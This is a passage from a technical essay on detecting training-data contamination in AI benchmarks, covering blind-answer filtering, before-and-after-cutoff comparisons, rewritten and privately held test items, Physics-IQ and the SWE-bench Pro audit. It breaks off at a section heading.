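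### Filtering out questions that models can answer blind

Benchmark makers often remove questions that they find models can answer blind. Which questions remain depends on how many models must answer a question blind before it is removed. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote four-option questions about first-person videos for *CapMem* and removed those that at least three of four models answered blind. Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter method, B-Clean, which removes a question if any of the models under comparison answers it blind.

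Strict rules also discard many sound questions by chance. The table shows how often each rule would remove a four-option question if the models knew nothing about it and guessed independently.

| Source | Rule for removing a question | Removed by luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bamman and colleagues | All three models right, in effect | 1.6% |
| Liang and colleagues | At least three of four models right | 5.1% |
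| Asadi and colleagues | Any of three models right | 57.8% |

Lenient rules, by contrast, remove too few questions. A question that only one model has memorized will usually survive the first two rules, and this unequal recall distorts a ranking. The film filter mainly removed questions that all three models could answer, which would have raised all their scores together.

B-Clean removed between 74% and 77% of the questions from three benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The method probably explains part of this fall, because it keeps only questions that the model answered wrongly from the text alone, and a model that still relies partly on the text will do worse than chance on those. The cleaned score is therefore a poor estimate of how well GPT-5.1 reads microscope images, and Asadi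 and colleagues accept that such scores are only relative.

They also report that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places in the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. After cleaning, the two models were 1.1 points apart on one benchmark (about 430 questions) and 2.0 points apart on the other (about 510 questions). Differences that small could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

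Filtering creates a more serious bias when someone later tests a model that was not used for the filtering. Suppose two models can each answer 60% of the questions from the video, and each has also memorized an independent random 20%. The evaluator removes every question the first model has memorized. Ignoring guesses, the first model then scores 60%. The second scores 68%, because it has still memorized a fifth of the questions it cannot answer from the video. It appears eight points better, although the two models are equally able and memorized the same share of the original questions.

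As a second safeguard after filtering, Liang and colleagues include a model in their main comparison only if its blind accuracy is between 15% and 35%. All 12 models they report passed, with scores from 25.6% to 30.9%. But 30.9% is clearly above chance on 1,000 questions, where the standard error is about 1.4 points. That score corresponds to a *k* of 8%, and the upper limit of 35% would allow a *k* of 13%.

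GPT-5.2 had the lowest blind accuracy, but it was also one of the four models used for filtering. Removing questions it had answered made it more likely to pass, and a model from another company would not have that advantage. The rule could also exclude a model that is merely good at guessing. Publishing that model's blind accuracy next to its normal score would be more informative than leaving the model out.

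### Recall that only the input triggers

When a question gives the model no way to recognise the source, near-chance blind accuracy is weak evidence that the model did not train on it. In CapMem, 742 of the 1,000 questions are about videos from Ego4D, a public research collection. Suppose one asks where the person wearing the camera put the scissors. The question alone would not identify which of thousands of kitchens was meant, even to a model that had trained on the video and a written description of it. That model might still answer from memory when given the video.

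Films have a milder form of the same problem, because the title alone already prompts a model to recall much of what people have written about them. But a line of dialogue might help a model recall the rest of a scene from a published script. Given only the dialogue as text, Gemini 3 Flash scored 48.1% on the filtered film questions, 21.5 points above its blind accuracy. Some of that gain could come from recall.

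To test for this kind of recall, Bamman and colleagues asked models to name a film from five frames, at ten points in each film. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 28.4% of the time, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never did. None of the three answered questions more accurately for films it recognised more often, and for Gemini 3 Flash the correlation was slightly negative (−0.26). This is evidence against a large effect, but there were only about ten questions per film, and a model can remember a scene without producing the exact title.

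However, Gemini 3 Flash tended to do better with the full video on films where its accuracy without the video was also higher, with a correlation of 0.43. Leftover recall could explain this, as could easier questions about some of the films.

Another check is to give the model the wrong input. In *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), the open-weight model InternVL3-38B had to say where a mass on a medical scan came from. It answered "pituitary gland" whether it saw the scan, an unrelated picture or a blank one, so the scan evidently made no difference to that answer. A blind test alone cannot establish this, because a model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the similar point that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model relied on the image.

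For films, an evaluator could show frames from a different part of the film, to help the model recognise it without seeing the scene in question. If the model's accuracy rose well above its accuracy with the title and no frames, the frames had probably triggered recall that the title had not. The evaluator would need to choose the frames carefully, since a later scene can reveal the answer to a question about an earlier one.

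### Why the test does not transfer to video generators

A video generator has no question to answer or options to choose from, so there is no chance rate to compare its results with. Removing its input also changes the task. Without the opening frame, a generator tested on LabInstruct could still follow the written instruction and show a correct procedure in an invented laboratory, so a good result would not be a sign of recall.

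Removing the instruction and keeping the frame is more informative, but only for some tasks. If the frame shows a finger just above the "ZERO" button of a scale, any competent generator might show the finger pressing it. But in the lever task, the frame shows hangers at the marks numbered 8 and 6, and nothing in it indicates that they should stop at 2. If a generator moved them there in several separate runs without the instruction, it probably memorized the clip.

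To judge such a result, an evaluator would need to know how often a generator that was not trained on the clip would do the same. The evaluator could estimate that rate by testing open-data generators whose published training data does not include the clip. A failure to reproduce the clip would be weak evidence that a generator was not trained on it, since a generator that learned from captioned videos may need the words of the instruction to reproduce it.

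## Comparing material from before and after the training cutoff

A training cutoff divides a benchmark's material into items a model may have trained on and items it probably hasn't. Suppose a closed model solves 80% of programming problems published before its cutoff and 70% of similar problems published afterwards. Many researchers would read the drop as a sign of contamination. They call the comparison a natural experiment because the cutoff, rather than the researchers, sorts the items into two groups.

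Unlike a real experiment, this one does not assign items at random, so the later problems may simply be harder. As before, exposure helps on a share *e* of the earlier items, with a success rate of *r*. Without exposure, the success rates would be *c*<sub>1</sub> on the earlier items and *c*<sub>2</sub> on the later ones. If the model has seen none of the later items, the scores *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> for the two periods differ by

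$$s_1 - s_2 = e\,(r - c_1) + (c_1 - c_2)$$

Here *e*(*r* − *c*<sub>1</sub>) is the gain from exposure and *c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub> is the change in difficulty. The evaluator sees only their sum, so a fall of ten points could come entirely from harder problems after the cutoff. If the later problems are easier, they could cancel out a gain from exposure and leave the score unchanged.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, looked for a further sign of exposure by testing whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on Codeforces problems whose names or numbers appeared more often in public GitHub code. The problems were published between 2010 and 2023, and both models had a cutoff of September 2021. After adjusting for each problem's official difficulty rating, they found that each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the GitHub count was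 associated with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4's program would pass a test case, for problems published before the cutoff. For later problems there was no association. Difficulty alone would not obviously produce this pattern, but newer problems have also had less time to be copied, and Roberts and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out other hidden causes.

### LiveCodeBench and where it stands in 2026

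*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 problems from contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and May 2024, each labelled with its contest date. An evaluator can therefore limit a test to problems newer than the model's training cutoff, or newer than its release if the company gives no cutoff.

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, when DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's score dropped on LeetCode problems from November 2023, its stated training cutoff. But GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no sharp change, so LeetCode probably had not suddenly become much harder. Every model's scores on AtCoder problems were also fairly steady, so DeepSeek's model had probably been trained on the LeetCode problems in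 particular.

Smaller drops in score after the cutoff are less convincing evidence that a model trained on the earlier problems. Codestral solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. If the 511 problems are spread evenly over the months, that difference is less than two standard errors. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so a low score in a single month is weak evidence.

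LiveCodeBench no longer allows this comparison for current models. Its sixth release has 1,055 problems, the latest from April 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. systems-analysis.ru reports that the official repository still listed this release as the latest in July 2026. *BioStudyBench* (2026) lists developer-reported training cutoffs for eight recent models, ranging from September 2025 for Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. Every LiveCodeBench problem predates all of these cutoffs, so exposure could raise a model's score on the entire test without causing a drop on problems from any later date. The test has also become too easy to separate the best models. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* page shows Claude Fable 5.1 in first place with 90.52% in September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

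Other benchmarks use new material to stay ahead of training cutoffs. According to *Position* (2026), LiveBench was designed to replace about a sixth of its questions every month. *BioStudyBench* uses only studies that first appeared after June 2026. A test made entirely of new items can give a score less affected by prior exposure, but it cannot measure how much exposure would have raised scores on older items.

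### Two kinds of question from the same papers

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that the result of a date comparison can depend on how the questions are written. They drew on 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write questions from the theorems. After another model and people checked the questions, 1,643 remained, from 1,098 papers. Each has one correct answer and takes more than five steps of reasoning. One asks for an explicit limit on how long a bounded sequence that only rises or only falls can go before it stays almost still for a given stretch.

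The researchers tested eight models with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. They also took the abstracts of 400 of the papers, removed five terms from each, and had three of the models fill in the blanks. The table shows each model's accuracy after its cutoff minus its accuracy before, so a negative number means accuracy was lower after the cutoff.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Reasoning questions, physics | Reasoning questions, maths | Blanks in abstracts |
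|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | +1.6 | +2.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | +4.4 | +2.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.1 | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.9 | +3.1 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.4 | −5.2 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.5 | +4.1 | −1.5 |
| o3-mini | +4.9 | −3.5 | – |
| o4-mini | +3.7 | +1.6 | −0.7 |

Average accuracy on the reasoning questions was 2.19 points higher for those from after the cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 3.78. That interval is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the 16 results were independent, but all eight models answered the same questions in each subject. If the later physics questions happened to be easier, all eight physics results would rise together. The average rise was 3.6 points in physics and only 0.8 in mathematics, where two models' scores fell.

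The drops in accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank questions are also small. Five blanks in each of 400 abstracts give 2,000 answers, about half on each side of the cutoff, so the standard error of the difference is at least two points. None of the three drops is clearly distinguishable from zero. Zhang and colleagues found larger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, for GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they made blanks in the abstracts of the papers behind RealMath, an earlier question set. RealMath had reported no drop after the cutoff on its own questions.

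Even a real drop in fill-in-the-blank accuracy on abstracts from after the cutoff wouldn't prove that the models remembered the earlier ones. Newer papers use newer terms, and a model may fail to supply them because they were rare throughout its training data, not just because those particular papers weren't in it.

### Rewriting problems without changing the solution

Zhang and colleagues then had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the names, setting and test values but keeping the method of solution. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given total. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on original problems from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, but showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions.

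Rewriting had a weaker effect on multiple-choice questions about news events from Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini's fall shrank from 7.6 to 5.0 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 2.7 to 0.6, while GPT-4 went from a fall of 1.0 to a rise of 2.8. It makes sense that GPT-4o mini's fall largely remained, since the wording of a question doesn't reveal who won an election, and a model that hasn't read about the event must guess in either version. GPT-4's rise is odd for the same reason, and may come from chance or from clues that the rewriting introduced.

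To see whether reasoning questions are less closely tied to their sources than blanks are, the researchers used influence functions. These estimate how much a model's answer would change if a given training document had counted for slightly more. For a document *z*, the estimate is

$$\text{influence}(z) \approx -\nabla f^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where *f* is the log-probability of the answer and *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on the document. The symbol ∇ marks how each quantity changes with the weights, *G* approximates the curvature of the loss, *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. A document scores highly if a little more training on it would make the answer more probable.

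Zhang and colleagues chose 40 arXiv papers from OLMo 2 7B's published training data and ranked them among 10,000 training documents. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first in 77.5% of cases and always in the top three. For the reasoning questions, it ranked first in 17.5% of cases and in the top three in 25%.

This is weaker evidence of recall than it looks. The formula uses only the finished model's weights, so an abstract the model had never seen could also rank highly for a question that copies most of the abstract's words. The ranking also doesn't show whether the model answered correctly. The 17.5% figure is far above the roughly 1 in 10,000 chance that a random document would rank first, so some reasoning questions evidently kept a close connection to their papers.

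### What a missing fall means

Zhang and colleagues believe that rewriting stops a model from recognising the source, so the date comparison fails to detect contamination. They say that if scores don't fall after the cutoff, this does not prove there was no contamination. A less worrying interpretation is that having read a paper gives a model little help with a question that takes five new steps of reasoning, so its score is still about right even though it has seen the source.

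By the formula above, scores should fall after the cutoff if exposure raised scores on the earlier questions and had no effect on the later ones. Easier later questions could cancel this fall even if the earlier scores were inflated, and Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results. If exposure added three points to the earlier scores but the later questions were five points easier, scores would rise by two points after the cutoff. The fall could also disappear if exposure helped equally with unseen questions, as it did in the murder-mystery experiments of Spiesberger and colleagues, where training on half of the items raised scores on all of them.

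The less worrying interpretation seems more likely for most of the reasoning questions, because few papers appear often enough in training data for a model to memorise their theorems. That interpretation does not explain the LiveCodeBench result, since the rewritten problems need the same reasoning as the originals. The models probably depended on recognising the original wording. If so, the rewriting should have lowered their scores on the earlier problems, by removing the benefit of exposure, and left their scores on the later ones unchanged. A rise in the later scores would suggest that the rewriting made the problems easier. Zhang and colleagues plot the monthly scores but do not estimate the changes in the earlier and later scores separately.

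Comparing two models with different cutoffs would help separate the explanations. The cutoff is October 2023 for o3-mini and June 2024 for o4-mini, so only o4-mini could have trained on papers from the months between. If exposure helps with the reasoning questions, o4-mini's lead over o3-mini should be larger on those papers than on papers from after June 2024, which neither model could have trained on. Easier questions would raise both models' scores, so they should have little effect on the gap between them.

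A training experiment like Singh's would give a firmer answer. Two copies of an open-data model would each be trained on a different half of the papers, and a third copy on neither. If each of the first two did better on the half it was trained on, exposure would have helped and the date comparison would have missed it. If both beat the third equally on both halves, the benefit would have spread to unseen papers. If all three scored the same, training on the papers would have made little difference, at least for that model and that amount of training.

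When scores don't fall after the training cutoff, some benchmark makers conclude more than that result alone can support. *ResearchBench* (2025) reports similar scores on its full set of 2024 papers and on those published after July, and concludes that its method avoids contamination. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) makes a better case for its 403 programming olympiad problems because, besides comparing scores by date, it checks how familiar the tasks were and how closely the models' code resembled existing code. All three analyses found minimal evidence of contamination.

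### Changes in difficulty

Evaluators can use human results to control for differences in difficulty. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two mathematics competitions. If the score that put a contestant in the top tenth fell by five points between years, they expected the score of a model at that level to fall by five points too. On AIME, a well-known American competition, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher for the 2024 edition than this method predicts, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, which is less prominent and so probably less common in training data.

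This is good evidence against QwQ, but each AIME set has only 30 problems. For a model that solves about 80%, the standard error of the difference between two years is roughly ten percentage points. Many models shared the pattern, but they also answered the same 60 problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

*ECP-Bench* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two small models fine-tuned for the task as a rougher control. These and the leading models answered text questions about films, games and music, such as which studio made a film or how much it earned in its opening weekend. On titles released from January 2026 onwards, accuracy dropped by up to 19.1 points for the leading models, but by only 4.7 and 4.6 points for the fine-tuned ones. If the smaller drops occurred only because questions about newer titles were harder, recall would account for about 14 points of the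 largest drop. However, the small models may also have remembered some older titles, and fine-tuning may have prepared them for the newer ones.

Without a control, the results can be hard to interpret. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on competition problems from before its cutoff than on later ones. The pattern was consistent for the International Mathematical Olympiad but mixed or reversed for some other competitions. Only 29 problems came from after the cutoff, too few to separate the effect of exposure to the problems in training from differences between the competitions.

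### Uncertain dates and changing models

A model may not have been trained on everything from before its published cutoff, and may have been trained on some material from after it. *Dated Data* (2024) found that models often reflect an older version of Wikipedia than their stated cutoff suggests. Recent web collections contain many old copies of pages, and duplicate filters miss copies that differ slightly. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that a model can have several cutoffs, because each training phase may use data that end at a different time.

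If some of the later items have also reached the model, the fall shrinks. With equal difficulty in both periods, and with exposure helping on a share *e*<sub>1</sub> of the earlier items and *e*<sub>2</sub> of the later ones, it is

$$s_1 - s_2 = (e_1 - e_2)(r - c)$$

Suppose exposure raises a model's success rate from 60% to 100% on 30% of the earlier items. Its overall success rate is then 12 points lower on the later items if they are all new to it, but only 4 points lower if exposure has the same effect on 20% of them.

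An item's date can also mislead, because its content may be older. Balunovic and colleagues found that eight problems from AIME 2025 and one from HMMT 2025 had already appeared online in similar form. *BioStudyBench* dates each study by its earliest public version, a rule that excluded 95 candidates with older preprints. The equivalent for a YouTube clip would be to search for earlier uploads of the same footage, since a 2026 upload may show an experiment filmed in 2015.

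A safer approach is to combine dates with a direct test of what the model knows. *FutureBench* (2026) has 1,827 questions about events from before the models' cutoffs and 1,802 about later events. It also tests the model on each question without supporting text, so it doesn't have to assume that a model knows every earlier event. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after some date is no substitute, because models still use that knowledge, according to evidence cited in *BioStudyBench*.

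Companies can also change a closed model after its cutoff. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Balunovic and colleagues reduce the risk by testing models between a few hours and a few days after a competition ends, which leaves a company little time to train the model on the problems. If someone repeats the test six months later under the same model name, the model could have been trained on the problems by then.

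Web search creates a similar problem during the test, because a model may find solutions published after its training cutoff. This seems to fit what *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls acquired contamination, which arises in a particular run and which nobody can rule out when releasing a benchmark. Search could hide a drop in scores on newer items by supplying their answers, or exaggerate the drop if older items have more solutions online. Zhang and colleagues ran their models without search and included open-weight models hosted by other companies, in case the closed services were running searches the researchers couldn't see.

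Evaluators who compare many models should also expect some scores to drop by chance. *MathConstruct* (2025), for example, tested 12 models on reworded problems. One of them, o1-mini, scored 4.0 points lower on the new wording, with an uncertainty of 3.6 points. That drop would be significant if only one model had been tested, but it is not significant after correcting for all 12.

### Comparisons by date on video

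*DataVista* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for models that answer questions about video. Its benchmark has 6,775 questions about 961 YouTube videos that explain data with animated charts, divided by upload date into groups of 214, 399 and 348 videos. GPT-5 did better on videos from 2026 than on those from before 2025, answering 69.9% and 63.2% of the questions correctly. It came out in 2025, so it could not have trained on the 2026 videos unless OpenAI later updated it.

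This is evidence against a large benefit from exposure, but how Xie and colleagues built the benchmark may have hidden a smaller one. They removed classic films, television episodes and the best-known work of top creators, which models are most likely to have memorized. They also dropped questions that Gemini 3 Flash could answer from the text alone. Without the video, five other models also scored 23 to 32 points higher on the dropped questions than on the rest. If models have memorized more about older videos, this filter would have removed more of the easy questions about those videos, leaving a harder set. The 6.7-point rise is probably too large to be chance, given about seven questions per video, so the older and newer questions may well differ in difficulty.

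As with the arXiv papers, the questions were new even when the videos were old. A model that had trained on a video might still have to read a number off a chart to answer, and in that case that training would help little.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison by date for video generators. An evaluator could do one with LabInstruct by splitting its 81 source videos at a generator's cutoff, if the company disclosed it, but the test would detect only large effects. If the average score varies from video to video with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of 40 videos has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Exposure would have to raise the score by about nine points to be detectable, nearly five times the gap between first and third place. Comparing two generators with different cutoffs would again help control for difficulty, if enough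 of the videos dated from between the cutoffs.

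## Sources that were never published

A publication date is only a rough guide to what a model has seen. Evaluators can avoid relying on dates by using material that had never been public when the model's training ended. They can film new footage, write problems and keep them private, or generate material with software. They can also keep the test on their own server, so that developers learn their models' scores but never see the questions.

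Keeping a test on a server protects it less when the model being tested is closed. The test's holder can run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it has to send every question for a closed model to the company's service, where the company could record the questions.

A benchmark can combine these forms. For *PhysicsMind*, Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026) filmed tabletop experiments on balance, levers and inertia, and simulated similar ones with a physics program. They plan to release the data once their paper is accepted, after which developers could train on it.

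### New recordings of physical events

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes Physics-IQ, a benchmark for video generators that uses footage the researchers filmed themselves. It has 66 scenes, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The researchers staged each scene twice and recorded it from three angles with fixed cameras, which gave 396 videos of eight seconds each. A generator receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that clip if it works from a single image, usually with a text description. It must then produce the next five seconds.

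A program compares the result with the real continuation. It marks the areas of the picture where something moves and calculates

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area with motion in both videos}}{\text{area with motion in either video}}$$

A second measure also requires the motion to happen at the same moment, and a third accounts for how much motion there is at each point. The fourth, mean squared error (MSE), compares the videos pixel by pixel.

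Even two real recordings of the same event don't match perfectly, because small differences in friction or position change what happens. The two takes had an average overlap of 0.678 for place, 0.535 for place and time, and 0.577 for place and amount. Motamed and colleagues used these figures as the ceiling. With *v* as the generated video's average result on a measure and *r* as the second take's, the score is

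$$\text{score} = 100\left[\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\text{3 overlaps}}\frac{v}{r} - \left(v_{\text{MSE}} - r_{\text{MSE}}\right)\right]$$

A score of 100 means the output matches the first take about as well as the second take does. *GEOPHYS* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes the motion in such an output as indistinguishable from that in a real second take.

In 2025, the best of eight generators, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 when given the three-second opening. Runway Gen 3 had the best score from a single image, 22.8. The clips had never been online, so the generators could not have memorized them. They had probably trained on videos of many similar events, but this does not always help. In an early trial, Google's Lumiere turned a red pool table green as soon as it began to generate, presumably because most pool tables in its training data were green.

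The low scores reflect more than a poor understanding of physics. OpenAI's original Sora came last with 10.0, partly because it often cut to a new shot, which ruins the overlap even when objects move realistically within each shot.

### What happened after the release

Motamed and colleagues published all the videos, so newer generators may have trained on the exact continuations they have to produce. Scores have since doubled. *Cosmos 3* (2026), which presents a family of NVIDIA models, reports that its larger generator scored 59.7 when given the three-second opening and 43.8 when given a single image. When a separate program picked the best of several outputs, the scores rose to 63.4 and 48.9.

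Better generators may explain the whole rise in scores, but the benchmark can no longer rule out recall of its videos. A perfect copy of the first take would score well above 100, because it would match that take better than the second take does. In the worst case, for which there is no evidence, perfect copies of a little over a third of the clips could account for the entire score of 59.7, even if the other outputs had no overlap with the real videos.

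To check for memorisation, researchers could stage the 66 scenes again and keep the new recordings private. A generator that predicts the physics should do about as well on the new recordings as on the old ones, while one that memorised the old recordings should do worse.

The release did allow outsiders to find faults in the test. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found problems with more than half of the 198 test samples. In 69 of them the text description was unclear or wrong, and 59 recordings contained artifacts, meaning movement that was not part of the physical effect. Rädsch and colleagues corrected the descriptions, adapted them to each generator and removed the artifacts from the scoring. They also gave every sample its own ceiling:

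$$s_n = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\!\left(1,\frac{r_{n,\text{MSE}}}{v_{n,\text{MSE}}}\right) + \sum_{\text{3 overlaps}}\min\!\left(1,\frac{v_n}{r_n}\right)\right]$$

Here *v<sub>n</sub>* and *r<sub>n</sub>* are the results for sample *n* alone. Suppose the two real takes overlap by 0.9 in one scene and 0.3 in another. The original formula divides by the average, 0.6, so a generator that equalled the second take in both scenes would score 1.5 in the first scene and 0.5 in the second. The new formula gives it 1 in both scenes.

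Together, the changes reordered the six generators that Rädsch and colleagues tested, with a correlation of only 0.46 between the old and new rankings (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order). The test had been inaccurate even though its clips were new footage that the earlier models could not have trained on.

The open-weight generator Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. It lost the most when the artifacts were removed and was the only model to do worse with the new descriptions. Some artifacts are chance events that nobody could predict from the description or the opening frame, so a generator that reproduced them had probably memorised the clip. But a generator that adds a lot of movement would also overlap with artifacts by accident. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to look for those chance events in Wan's videos.

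The corrected benchmark still uses the original clips, so the correction doesn't reduce the chance that a model trained on them. *Get the Next Moment Right* used this benchmark in November 2026 to test generators on the same 198 samples.

### Clips generated for the test

*RoboGaze* (2026) describes a benchmark that takes its starting scenes and instructions from public robot datasets but uses new videos. Five generators produced 914 clips of robots handling objects, and human annotators recorded what went wrong in each clip, when and how badly. The benchmark tests models on finding these faults, not on generating video.

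A model that had trained on one of the public datasets might recognise the robot and predict how the task should end. But it could not have memorised the fault, because the fault did not exist until a generator made the clip. In one example, a robot's hand passes through a cup between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds. Having memorised the original recording, in which the hand presumably grips the cup normally, might even cause the model to miss the error.

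This protection does not cover tests of video generators. A generator given the same starting scene and instruction could still continue the original recording from memory, as it could with a LabInstruct clip.

### Unpublished calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each answer had to be easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some problems came from unpublished research notes, but more often a specialist took a calculation from a recent paper and changed its conditions. For example, one paper calculated a property of black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem is to calculate it in four dimensions. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less.

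Chandra and colleagues ran each model once with web search and once without:

| Problems solved out of 50 | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

This is strong evidence that the best models can do research calculations they have not seen before. Knowing the old answers doesn't give a model the new ones, and copying from the source could lead it to a wrong answer. For example, with web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas for the four-dimensional problem and got it wrong.

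Some specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out a leak. But several of Astra's correct answers were first counted as wrong because the specialists had made errors. A model reciting a leaked solution would have repeated those errors, so Astra was not reciting one, at least on these problems.

The problems were new, but many require formulas from published papers. The models did about as well without looking up the formulas. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Astra's score therefore reflects both recall of the sources and new calculation, and a physicist using Astra would want both.

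The researchers have now published the problems, so later models may have trained on them. A solution to one problem had already appeared in the literature soon after the experiments.

### Problems with no known answer

An unsolved problem offers even better protection, because there is no answer to leak. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs. For large *n*, a carefully chosen grid gives more, though the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

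An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The model may have learned every technique it used from published papers, but it could not have recalled the disproof itself.

Unsolved problems are less useful for comparing models. One success does not show how often a model succeeds unless its developer also reports the problems it failed to solve. A failure is hard to interpret because the problem may be too difficult for any current model or person. Each problem also can't be reused after its solution is published, since later models can train on that solution.

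The disproof and the physics results can't validate a score on a public test. They make it more believable that a leading model could solve public problems without recall, but not that it did. GPT-5.2 was strong at programming and still seems to have used what it remembered of Django's release notes. Ability in mathematics or physics is also little evidence of how well a model understands films, and no evidence about a different company's video generator.

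### A private twin of a public test

To check a public score directly, evaluators need new items that match the old ones in difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), researchers at the data company Scale AI tried this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They commissioned about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private. They compared the two sets on how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were.

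As with a comparison by date, the gap between a model's two scores is the gain from exposure plus any difference in difficulty. Matching the sets was meant to keep the difference in difficulty small. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while many leading models showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probabilities to the text of the GSM8K problems, which suggests that the drops were partly due to memorisation.

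For a model that solves about 70% of the problems, the standard error of the difference is nearly two points, so an 8-point drop is clear evidence that the public problems were easier for that model, but a drop of two or three points is not. The comparison would show little for today's best models, because a model that solves 98% of the private problems can gain at most two points from exposure to the public ones.

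In a more recent physics comparison, *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports how much reinforcement learning improved a model with 7 billion parameters. The model gained 5.6 and 5.9 points on two sets of problems adapted from public material, and 5.7 points on TPBench, a private benchmark. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that the benchmark's first version had 57 problems, none from public collections.

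The similar gains suggest that the new training did not work mainly by passing on memorised solutions, but the scores themselves may still partly reflect recall. If the model had already memorised some of the public problems, its scores would have been higher both before and after the training, so the memorisation would not show up in the gain.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, because its probing had found that models recalled less of it. SWE-bench Pro draws coding tasks from public and private repositories. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

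An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI's coding agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. The faults included tests that rejected correct solutions or accepted incomplete ones, and descriptions that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour.

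These faults make the 80.3% hard to interpret. By the lower count, 531 of the 731 tasks are sound. A model that passes 80.3% of all tasks passes 587, so at least 56 of those must be broken. Tests that accept incomplete solutions were the main fault in about 30 tasks, which leaves at least 26 passes on tasks with overly strict tests or with missing or misleading instructions. By the engineers' count, the same calculation gives at least 36 such passes.

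As on SWE-bench Verified, a model could pass such a task by remembering the developer's code or by guessing the missing details. OpenAI does not say how much of the rise came from exposure, and the models also became much better at programming in those eight months.

When OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, it took models' lower recall of the tasks as a reason to trust it, but a test can be less contaminated and still have faulty tasks. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new tasks specifically for testing models. A fix written for a real project often comes with tests that check only that change, and sometimes with a description that assumes the reader knows about a long discussion between the programmers.

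### How private tests wear out

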